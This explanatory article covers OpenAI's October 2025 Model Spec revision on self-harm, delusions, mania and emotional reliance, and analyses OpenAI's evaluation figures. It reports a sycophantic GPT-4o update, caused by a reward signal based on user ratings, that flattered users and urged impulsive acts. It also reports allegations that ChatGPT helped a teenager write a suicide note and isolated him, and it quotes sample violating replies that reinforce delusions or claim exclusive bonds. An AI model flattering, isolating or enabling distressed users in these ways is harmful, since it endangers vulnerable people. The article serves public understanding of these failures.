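# OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec revision on emotional reliance and mental health

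## The Model Spec and the events that led to the revision, up to October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its AI models should behave. According to its release notes, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the people around them and extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania. The change matters because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, some of them in a crisis, and because the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had blamed older wording of the document in a court filing five days earlier.

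### What the Model Spec is

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has since replaced it several times with dated versions. The most relevant here are those of 12 February, 12 September and 27 October 2025. OpenAI placed the February text in the public domain, so anyone may copy or adapt it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

Part of the document is an overview for human readers. The rest is instructions to the model, many with short sample exchanges that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three aims: to give developers and users useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. These aims can conflict, and OpenAI settles the conflicts by giving every instruction a rank, which it calls a level of authority.

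| Level | Who issues instructions at this level | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and the detailed policies under it | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the same texts or through hidden "system messages" | Root-level rules |
| Developer | Firms and programmers who build on OpenAI's models | Root and system instructions |
| User | The person typing | Root, system and developer instructions |
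| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults in the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

Each section of the Model Spec carries one of these ranks. A user-level section is a default that a developer or user can switch off only with an explicit instruction. A guideline can also be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. No instruction can override a root-level rule. OpenAI introduced the five-level order in September 2025. Until then, it called the top rank "Platform" and gave its own system messages the same rank. Since the change, those messages can't override the firmest rules either.

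The Model Spec does not guarantee how a model will act. In both the February and October versions, OpenAI concedes that its production models, the ones the public uses, "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI later explained why in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The writers usually aim for behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it never covers every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. So when ChatGPT gives a harmful reply, either the written rule allowed it or the model broke the rule. Much of the argument in 2025 was about which of these had happened.

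### The rules of February 2025

Two sections of the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dealt with users in distress. One, "Do not encourage self-harm", had the top rank. It barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and required it to convey that the user is not alone and to urge immediate help if danger is imminent. In the sample exchange, a user asks about suicide methods, and the compliant assistant declines, expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line.

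The other section, "Support users in mental health discussions", was only a user-level default. Under it, the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without judgment and, where appropriate, suggest further support. It should not offer diagnoses, recommend particular medication or give unrealistic reassurance. It also "should never change or quit the conversation", a clause that became important later. OpenAI's samples leave little doubt that it meant this. When a user says they may kill themselves, changing the subject and curtly referring them to a therapist and a hotline both count as violations.

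There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since a person in crisis may take a refusal as one more rejection. But it relies on the model responding well however long the conversation lasts. Neither section covers delusions, mania or attachment to the model.

### A sycophantic model, and two studies of emotional use

The February text contained a section against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is untruthful or against their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative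 emotions. OpenAI connected this behaviour with mental health and "emotional over-reliance".

The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

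Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision. Its launch checks had no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on emotional reliance. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). It began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day.

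Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted, despite "an entire section" of the Spec on the subject. This looks like a fairly clear case of a model breaking a written rule, so better wording would not have helped much, though a test for the behaviour might have. More broadly, OpenAI concluded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

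OpenAI did have some data on emotional use of ChatGPT. On 21 March, a month before the update, it and the MIT Media Lab had announced two studies in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

The first study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence in more than 3 million real conversations. It also collected 4,076 survey answers and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these heavy users almost never set off most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore hide the people most at risk. The study was observational, so it could not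 separate the model's effects from those of events such as a divorce or a bereavement.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the four weeks. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day under one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a choice of topics (personal, impersonal or free). At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Voice users did somewhat better than text users at equal usage, but this advantage shrank with long daily use. Outcomes were no worse with the engaging voice than with the neutral one.

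I would not rely too much on the trial, because its result about heavy use is a correlation. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people a voice and a topic, but not an amount of use. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but lonelier people may still have been the ones who kept talking.

There was also no comparison group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across all participants may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18, so neither covers a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for hours a day.

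### The summer of 2025

By the summer, journalists were describing much worse outcomes than loneliness. Landymore, in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*, recounts press reports of a man who died in a confrontation with police after falling in love with a ChatGPT persona, and of others who were jailed or involuntarily hospitalized after becoming entranced by the chatbot. Euronews' *OpenAI adds mental health safeguards to ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 30-year-old autistic man who was reportedly hospitalized with manic episodes. Such reports don't show how common these breakdowns are, and they rarely establish whether the chatbot started a breakdown or worsened one that had already begun. For more than a month, OpenAI sent news outlets the same prepared statement regardless of the case.

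On 4 August, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that there had been instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare but gave no number. It introduced break reminders for long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help users think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, instead of deciding for them. It also reported that more than 90 physicians had helped it build ways of grading complex conversations. Landymore compared the break reminders to the "gamble responsibly" line in betting advertisements. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) called the admission surprising and encouraging, but doubted OpenAI's sincerity given its record of putting profit before safety.

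Three days after the admission, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some in terms that suggested grief, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Olson notes in *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* that OpenAI responded by letting users choose their model. In mid-August it also made GPT-5 warmer. The protest is consistent with a small finding by Phang and colleagues that heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. The protest also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the warmth that worried its critics. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on 10 August that if a user is mentally fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that", Futurism reported.

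### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports their allegations that the chatbot had harmful conversations with him for months, helped him write a suicide note and kept him from reaching out to family and friends. He had started by using it for homework. The parents also alleged that Altman had brought forward GPT-4o's release in 2024 to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their demands included age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. The last demand conflicts with the clause about never quitting the conversation.

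In a brief first response, an OpenAI spokesperson extended the company's sympathies to the family and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI defended itself in court only after the October revision.

The family's amended complaint does blame the Model Spec. They filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 22 October, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports, and the allegation has three steps:

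- In July 2022 OpenAI's internal guidelines told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
- In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". According to TIME, the same guidance still barred the model from encouraging self-harm.
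- In February 2025, two months before the death, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of forbidden subjects. It placed them instead among "risky situations" in which the model should "take extra care", as Futurism describes the filing.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI did this to keep users engaged. One of them, Jay Edelson, called it an "intentional decision" in an interview with TIME. The charge is more serious than the one in August. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* describes a move from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct". To succeed, the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

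The February text supports part of this. It includes the clause about never quitting, and OpenAI did treat a change of subject as a violation. The third step is weaker than it sounds, because the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm kept the highest rank in that version, regardless of its heading. If ChatGPT helped with a suicide note, as the family alleges, it broke that ban. The clause about never quitting may still have done damage by keeping the model in conversations that it then handled badly. Settling this would require evidence beyond the wording, about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and what its staff knew. The claim that OpenAI was motivated by engagement also remains an allegation.

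### OpenAI's responses before the revision

On the day of the first complaint, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade over many messages. This was a serious concession because Adam Raine had spent hours a day with the chatbot, according to the amended complaint. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI still called long conversations a "particularly challenging setting". The February Model Spec briefly mentions another problem with length. When a conversation exceeds what the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of the history and favours the newest and most relevant messages, so an early sign of danger could be lost.

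On 2 September, OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). ChatGPT already had a router, which picks a model for each message. OpenAI would now use it to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they apply safety guidelines more consistently. Parents would also be able to link their account to a teenager's and be notified if the system detected acute distress.

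OpenAI began the routing in September and changed which model received the conversations within weeks. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of its default model, to recognise distress better, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI stated in its release notes that Instant now did as well as the reasoning model on messages showing distress, and it began routing sensitive conversations from other non-reasoning models to Instant to speed up replies. The routing only helps if the router detects the distress, which is harder when a user hints at it or when it builds up slowly.

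On 14 October, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version within weeks with more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults from December. On 27 October, OpenAI published the revised Model Spec and its figures on how the updated model handled distressed users.

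## What the revision of 27 October 2025 says

OpenAI changed its guidance on users' well-being by extending the self-harm section to cover indirect signs of suicide risk, delusions and mania, and by adding a section called "Respect real-world ties". Both sections have root-level authority, so system messages, developers and users cannot override them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also made small edits elsewhere and clarified when a model may treat tool outputs as instructions.

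The changes are easiest to see by comparison with the version of 11 April 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) kept February's rules on self-harm and mental health word for word. OpenAI replaced that version on 12 September, but its release notes list no change to those rules, so the April wording probably stood until October.

| Subject | April 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Banned at the highest rank | Same wording and rank |
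| Indirect signs of suicide risk | No specific rule | Same response as to a stated intention; root level |
| Delusions and mania | No specific rule | Affirm the feelings, not the belief; root level |
| Attachment to the assistant, isolation | No specific rule | New section; root level |
| Conversations about mental health | User-level default, including "never change or quit the conversation" | Same wording and rank |

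OpenAI described the revision as making "longstanding goals more explicit". Earlier documents give this some support. The April text already told the model to encourage distressed users to seek support and to respect users' freedom to reach their own conclusions. In August, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would stop deciding for people whether to leave a partner. The September update added a rule against pursuing revenue for OpenAI, and OpenAI later described that section as also ruling out "non-beneficial time-on-site".

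But a goal is different from a published rule. OpenAI argues that the Model Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Before the October revision, someone whose chatbot had declared its love could not easily have told which it was from the text. The claim that these goals were longstanding may be true, but it also suits OpenAI, which faces a lawsuit over the older wording.

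### Indirect signs of self-harm

The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is unchanged, as is the sample in which a user asks for painless methods of suicide. OpenAI added a duty to respond in the same supportive way when the user has not stated any intention but the context "strongly suggests a credible risk". It gives two kinds of case: indirect expressions, such as a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away for good, and ambiguous statements that come with worrying details about distress or a means of self-harm.

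The new sample shows the second kind. A user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. In the compliant reply, the assistant expresses concern for the user's safety and points them to a professional or a crisis line. In the violation, it also expresses sympathy, but adds that most hardware stores sell rope. Sharing that fact here breaks a root-level rule despite the sympathy, although the model would share it with anyone else.

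This can deny help to someone who has just lost their home and wants rope to tie furniture to a van. In another root-level section, "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the model to read ambiguous requests charitably, but makes an exception for the safety limits in the part of the document that contains the self-harm rules. The self-harm rule therefore takes precedence once the risk is credible. The model could ask what the rope is for, but the compliant sample does not include that question. In the neighbouring section on crime, OpenAI forbids the model to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but doesn't state whether the same applies to self-harm.

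### Delusions

For delusions, the central instruction is to affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief "that might lead to mental or emotional distress". This limits the rule to beliefs that could hurt the person who holds them, so the model does not have to correct every false belief. In a sample elsewhere in the document, the assistant gives a hedged answer about whether the tooth fairy exists, because a parent may be asking with a child listening.

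OpenAI explains the rule through two examples about television newscasters. In the first, a user says that the newscasters can read their thoughts, and shows no distress. In the compliant reply, the assistant acknowledges that the user has noticed a strong link and mentions that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences. It then asks whether there were times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking, and it does not suggest a doctor or a hotline.

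In the second sample, the user adds that this is becoming stressful and asks for reasons why the newscasters may be targeting them. The compliant assistant says it is sorry, declines to explain why anyone would single the user out, and describes the experience as a possible symptom of stress. It suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives crisis contacts in case the user feels unsafe. OpenAI reprints the good reply from the first sample unchanged and grades it as having "minor issues" because it ignores the user's distress. The violating reply agrees with the user and invents hidden microphones and satellites to explain the surveillance.

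Distress therefore changes how much help the model should offer, but the model must not confirm the belief in either case. In the first sample, the compliant assistant tells the user "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which accepts only that the user noticed something. The violating one tells them that it "really does seem like they can pick up on what you're thinking", which accepts the user's explanation. A frightened or unwell reader could easily miss this small difference. The questions that follow differ more clearly. The good reply asks for counterexamples, while the bad one asks whether it happens more on certain channels, which invites the user to collect more evidence for the delusion.

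Neither of the compliant replies tells the user outright that the belief is false. A sample reply in OpenAI's post of the same day is firmer. It tells a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts that no aircraft or outside force can do that. Both approaches fit the rule, since neither affirms the belief, but OpenAI doesn't explain when to use which. It does say that the clinicians who rated replies for it sometimes disagreed about which ones were desirable.

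The gentler reply to the calm user is also debatable. The belief that others can read one's thoughts is a well-known symptom of psychosis, and a person who is already ill can hold it calmly. OpenAI seems to have judged that gentle questions would keep such a user talking and that an immediate referral might not. That may be right, but the Model Spec cites no evidence for it.

### Mania and the flight to Iceland

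The sample on mania best illustrates how the levels of authority work in practice. A user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and senses that they are getting closer to universal truths. They want to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots" and ask the assistant to find the cheapest direct flights to Iceland for the next day.

Normally a request to search for flights is just the kind of instruction the model should carry out. Under the procedure that OpenAI sets out, the model gets to a different answer as follows:

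1. It gathers every instruction that might apply. Here these include the user's request and the root-level rule on signs of mania.
2. It discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher-ranking one. Finding the flights would help the user act on what may be a manic episode, so the request drops out.
3. It answers under the instructions that remain. In the compliant sample, it acknowledges the user's energy, observes that they have slept very little and may be deciding impulsively, and encourages them to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one.

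In the example of a violation, the assistant celebrates the user's energy and lists cheap flights. This response would still break the rule if a travel company had built the app and told the model to answer every question about flights, because developer instructions, like user requests, rank below root-level rules. If OpenAI had made the rule a user-level default instead, the user's explicit request could well have overridden it.

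Arguing wouldn't help the user either, since OpenAI tells the model not to let users' messages change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule. New facts ought to help, because they change the situation without changing the rule. For example, a user might explain that a newborn baby had kept them awake and that the talk of universal truths was a joke. OpenAI includes no example of this.

Oddly, the assistant in the compliant reply neither searches for flights nor tells the user that it won't. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wants the model to tell users when it won't do what they asked. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles. The reply about the rope has the same gap. OpenAI may have thought that announcing a refusal would sound cold to someone in this state, but it doesn't say so. The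 user can find a flight on another website within a minute, so the practical benefit comes mostly from the assistant not encouraging the plan and suggesting sleep first.

OpenAI gives no list of criteria for telling mania from enthusiasm, only the instruction to "attempt to recognize" potential signs. The sample includes several: sleeplessness without tiredness, a sense of revelation, and a sudden trip with a grand purpose. Without most of these, the user could be a student who has just handed in a thesis after an all-nighter and wants a holiday. OpenAI says the examples in the Model Spec often lie near an important decision boundary, but this one, which it labels "prominent signs of mania", does not.

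OpenAI also gives no example here of the opposite mistake, treating a healthy, excited user as ill. It does include examples of overcaution elsewhere. In one, a user on a video call walks away from a pan on the stove, and the assistant should stay silent until it sees dark smoke. An earlier warning counts as a violation. A similar pair of good and bad responses for mania would have helped. OpenAI stresses that conversations with signs of mania or psychosis are extremely rare, so a model that reacted to weak signs would mostly be lecturing people who are fine.

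The model also has to recognise mania without naming it, because it should avoid diagnoses under the user-level section on mental health. The Iceland reply therefore describes only what the user has reported.

### Respect real-world ties

The second section has no predecessor in the April text. OpenAI makes four demands in it:

- The assistant should help users stay connected to the people and the world around them, including users who see it as a companion.
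- It may not enter into any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones.
- It should help users find their own way and not make their decisions for them.
- It may not "proactively escalate" emotional closeness, whether through undue familiarity or by starting to flirt.

The revision allows users to feel attached to the assistant as long as the attachment doesn't harm the rest of their lives. In the first sample, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks if that is okay. The compliant reply is friendly, calls a sense of closeness natural, and says the feelings are fine if they don't affect real-life relationships or cause withdrawal from what matters. It ends with a smiling emoji. In the violating reply, the assistant claims to feel a special connection too and says that it sees the user as others never could. OpenAI's internal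 guide to emotional reliance likewise distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

However, a model can rarely observe that, because it has access only to what the user types, and a person who has stopped seeing friends may not mention it. The sample reply states the condition but includes no question about whether the user meets it.

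Another example is closer to what the Raine family alleges about their son. A user feels like giving up on people and no longer talking to any friends. The compliant assistant accepts that a short break can be okay, warns that cutting everyone off may leave the user lonelier, and suggests that the user tell their friends how they feel. The violating assistant agrees that people let you down and recommends focusing on "what you already have here with me". If this rule had existed earlier, such a reply would have clearly breached the Model Spec, although preventing it would still have required training.

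The third demand adds the August promise about break-ups to the text. When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, the assistant should say that the decision is the user's alone, and it should ask when things began to change. Answering with a flat "yes" is a violation. This works well for ordinary doubts, but less well for a user whose partner is abusive. If the danger is imminent, a separate root-level rule requires the assistant to try to prevent harm. For mistreatment that poses no imminent danger, the sample gives no guidance on how plainly the assistant may speak.

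This respect for users' decisions is in some tension with the Iceland sample, where the model withholds help with a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's general rule is that the model should "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. Not searching for the flights fits that rule, but the rule doesn't settle what the model should say, which is most of what matters in these conversations.

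### Warmth and escalation

The revision's wording is weakest where it separates warmth from escalation, because it relies on terms like "undue" and "proactively". In its example, a user feels a little lonely one night. The compliant assistant says "I'm here if you'd like to talk" and asks what would help most. The violating assistant says that it wishes it could hold the user, that talking to them makes it happy, that they are special, and that it is always there for them.

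Some of the differences are clear enough to train on. The bad reply contains claims about the model's own feelings, a wish for physical contact, and praise that singles the user out. The assurance of being available is harder to classify. In the sample reply that OpenAI published the same day for a user who prefers AI to people, the model says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud", which is close to the phrase in the bad reply. The sample is presumably acceptable because the model also says it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them.

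It is also unclear whether the model may return affection or flirtation that the user starts. The word "proactively" suggests that it may. But in the romantic-feelings sample, the user expresses affection first, and OpenAI faults the bad reply partly for mirroring the user's emotion. The most consistent reading is that the model may be warm in return but may never present the bond as mutual and exclusive. The section doesn't mention romantic role-play at the user's request, which falls somewhere between the two.

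Every example in the section shows a single reply, but attachment usually grows over weeks, through messages that would each seem merely warm on their own. The ban on relationships that undermine human ones covers this in principle, but a model that judges one reply at a time could respond correctly in every example and still become someone's only company.

### What this means for companion apps

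Some developers use OpenAI's models to build companion apps, in which a character acts as a friend or partner. The new section is root-level, so these developers can't override it. They can still give the character a name, a personality and a friendly tone. Going by authority level alone, they can also override the rule against lying, which is a user-level default, so the character could describe the day it supposedly had. But they can't instruct it to discourage the user from seeing friends, to claim that nobody else understands the user, or to flirt first, and adult users can't opt in to this behavior either.

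The ban on proactive flirting is stricter than the ban on erotica, which the October text sets only at system level. OpenAI can lift a system-level rule with one of its own hidden messages, but it could not lift the flirting ban that way. Altman had promised erotica for verified adults two weeks before the revision. On a literal reading, an adult version of ChatGPT could write an explicit story on request but could not start flirting with the user.

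The choice of root level is surprising because OpenAI describes root-level rules as mostly preventing catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and damage to the chain of command, and says it prefers weaker defaults to avoid being paternalistic. Loneliness and dependence don't obviously belong on that list. The argument for root level is that the people most attached to a companion would be the first to switch off a default, and a developer who profits from long sessions would have a reason to do it for them. The drawback is that a root-level rule also restricts adults who enjoy such a companion without neglecting anyone.

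It is uncertain how much the rule restricts the industry. The rule applies only to replies from OpenAI's models, and only as far as training succeeds in making the models follow it. A developer can use another company's model, or keep OpenAI's and encourage attachment through parts of the app that the model doesn't control, such as notifications that say the character misses the user.

### The rule never to quit

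OpenAI left the user-level section on mental health unchanged, including the instruction that the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". The Raine family had attacked that clause in their amended complaint only five days earlier, too recently to read much into the lack of a reply. But in their first complaint, in August, they had already made a demand that conflicts with the clause.

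The text addresses part of the criticism, because the model can stay in a conversation without going along with it. In the sample about painless methods, the assistant refuses and then offers to keep listening. The refusal comes from a root-level rule and the listening from a user-level default, so the refusal takes priority if the two conflict. Taken literally, the Iceland reply also changes the conversation from flights to sleep, which the rule on mania permits because it ranks higher.

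The harder part of the criticism concerns long conversations. OpenAI had conceded in August that its safeguards can weaken over many messages, and "never" still applies after hours of conversation. Neither the extended self-harm section nor the new one includes a rule on when to suggest a break or hand the user over to a human. The model also may not contact help itself. In an example about a stranger outside a user's home, OpenAI marks the assistant as overstepping when it says it is contacting the police. A suicidal user therefore has to make the call, and the model can only keep urging them to.

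The clause is only a default, so others can override it. A school could set up a tutoring app to refer a distressed pupil to a counsellor and stop there. Without changing the Model Spec, OpenAI could give ChatGPT a similar instruction in a system message, or end a conversation through a product feature outside the model.

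## The figures OpenAI published and the first judgments of them

Alongside the new wording, OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT was handling distressed users. Its main estimate was that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. But this estimate describes the model update of 3 October, more than three weeks before the revised Model Spec came out. OpenAI measured the effect of training the model against its taxonomies, detailed internal guides that it has not published.

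The taxonomies and the new text probably overlap, since OpenAI says the revision only made longstanding goals more explicit. Staff may even have trained the model on a draft, but the figures can't measure the effect of publishing the rules. Some press coverage didn't clearly separate the model update from the Model Spec revision. heise online's *ChatGPT* described the update as a change to the "model specs", and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* credited the improvement to the new specification and the new model together.

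### How OpenAI measured the change

A taxonomy describes one kind of sensitive conversation and sets out which replies are ideal and which are undesired. OpenAI uses these guides both to teach the model and to score it. Clinicians helped with both jobs. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them wrote model answers, analysed or rated replies, or gave general advice. OpenAI then reported three kinds of result:

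- For production traffic (real conversations), it estimated how much less often the October GPT-5 gave replies that did not fully comply with the taxonomies than the August GPT-5 did.
- For the automated tests, it ran both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had other language models grade the replies.
- For the clinicians' ratings, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies and compared the October GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

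| Area | Failing replies in production, October against August GPT-5 | Automated compliance score, August to October GPT-5 | Undesired replies according to clinicians, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 65% fewer | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (n = 677) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (n = 507) |

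The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so they seem to count replies, not conversations or clinicians.

Comparing the columns requires converting the automated scores into failure rates. For psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of about 89%. The production estimate is a 65% cut, and the clinicians' figure is 39%. For emotional reliance, the cuts are 94%, 80% and 42%, in the same order. The three figures are close together only for self-harm, at 61%, 65% and 52%.

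Some of this spread is harmless, because OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose and a model can improve more on hard cases than on ordinary ones. But OpenAI's choice of cases also favors the new model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its published safety tests for GPT-5, the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A test made from a model's known failures will be harder for that model than for an equally good one with different weaknesses.

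The jump from 27% to 92% may also reflect overfitting, meaning that the model learned to pass this kind of test without improving as much in real conversations. OpenAI trained and graded the model with the same guides, and it hasn't said how much the test conversations differed from the training ones. The best evidence against pure overfitting is the production estimate, because it covers conversations that nobody wrote as a test. The clinicians also saw an improvement. The model very likely got better, though probably by less than the automated scores suggest.

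### The clinicians' figures

The clinicians' results deserve the most weight because they are the only ones that rest directly on human judgment. They are also the hardest to compare with the other results, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other measures use the August GPT-5 as the baseline. OpenAI doesn't explain this choice, which heise online found puzzling.

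Using GPT-4o as the baseline should have made the October improvement look larger, since GPT-5 was already ahead of GPT-4o in August. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. For every 100 bad replies from GPT-4o, the August GPT-5 would then have given fewer than 75. The clinicians found a 39% reduction from GPT-4o, so the October version would have given 61. On these numbers, the October update removed less than a fifth of the remaining bad replies, compared with the 65% that OpenAI estimated from production traffic. This calculation is rough because the 25% and 39% figures come from different sets of conversations.

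Disagreement between the clinicians could explain part of the gap. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If some raters reject replies that others consider good, even an excellent model will get quite a few rejections, and a real improvement will look smaller than it is.

The clinicians' agreement rate of 71% to 77% is hard to judge without knowing how many replies they approved. Two raters who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), nearly as often as the clinicians did. An automated score of 97% means close agreement with OpenAI's guide, on questions where experts often disagree.

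OpenAI also gives no absolute failure rates for the clinicians' ratings or for replies in production. A 39% reduction could mean that failures fell from 50% of replies to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. heise online concluded that more than 20% of replies still fall short, but an 80% reduction leaves a fifth of the earlier failures, which could be a tiny share of all replies.

### What the tests leave out

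OpenAI's post describes the automated scores as compliance "with our desired behaviors". The addendum gives the same scores for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance to one more decimal place, but calls the metric "not_unsafe". This metric checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A model that answered every sad remark with a hotline number and a polite refusal might score very well on it.

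A defensive reply protects OpenAI in court whether or not it helps the user, and outsiders can't check how far the taxonomies reward such replies. The two sample replies in the post are some evidence that the taxonomies don't reward only defensive ones. In the one about aircraft stealing thoughts, the model offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests people to talk to, and asks what feels most frightening.

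OpenAI published less evidence on long conversations, although it had admitted in August that its models were weaker in them. It built a new set of long, difficult conversations and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The accompanying chart covers only requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide, not other failures such as a model reinforcing a user's delusion over weeks.

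OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies, and failures are independent, a user who makes 20 such requests has about a 36% chance of never getting a bad answer. In WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, made a more modest claim, saying that the company now sees "much less of this gradual decline" but still has room to improve.

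A few scores outside mental health fell slightly with the update. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and scores on two of the six image tests fell by half a point or less. Most other safety scores rose, including all four for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI doesn't say whether the work on distress caused the declines. If it did, the trade-off looks modest, but the addendum includes no test of how often the model treats a healthy user as a person in crisis.

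### How many people are affected

OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations are. Altman had said earlier in October that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the estimates can be converted into numbers of people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
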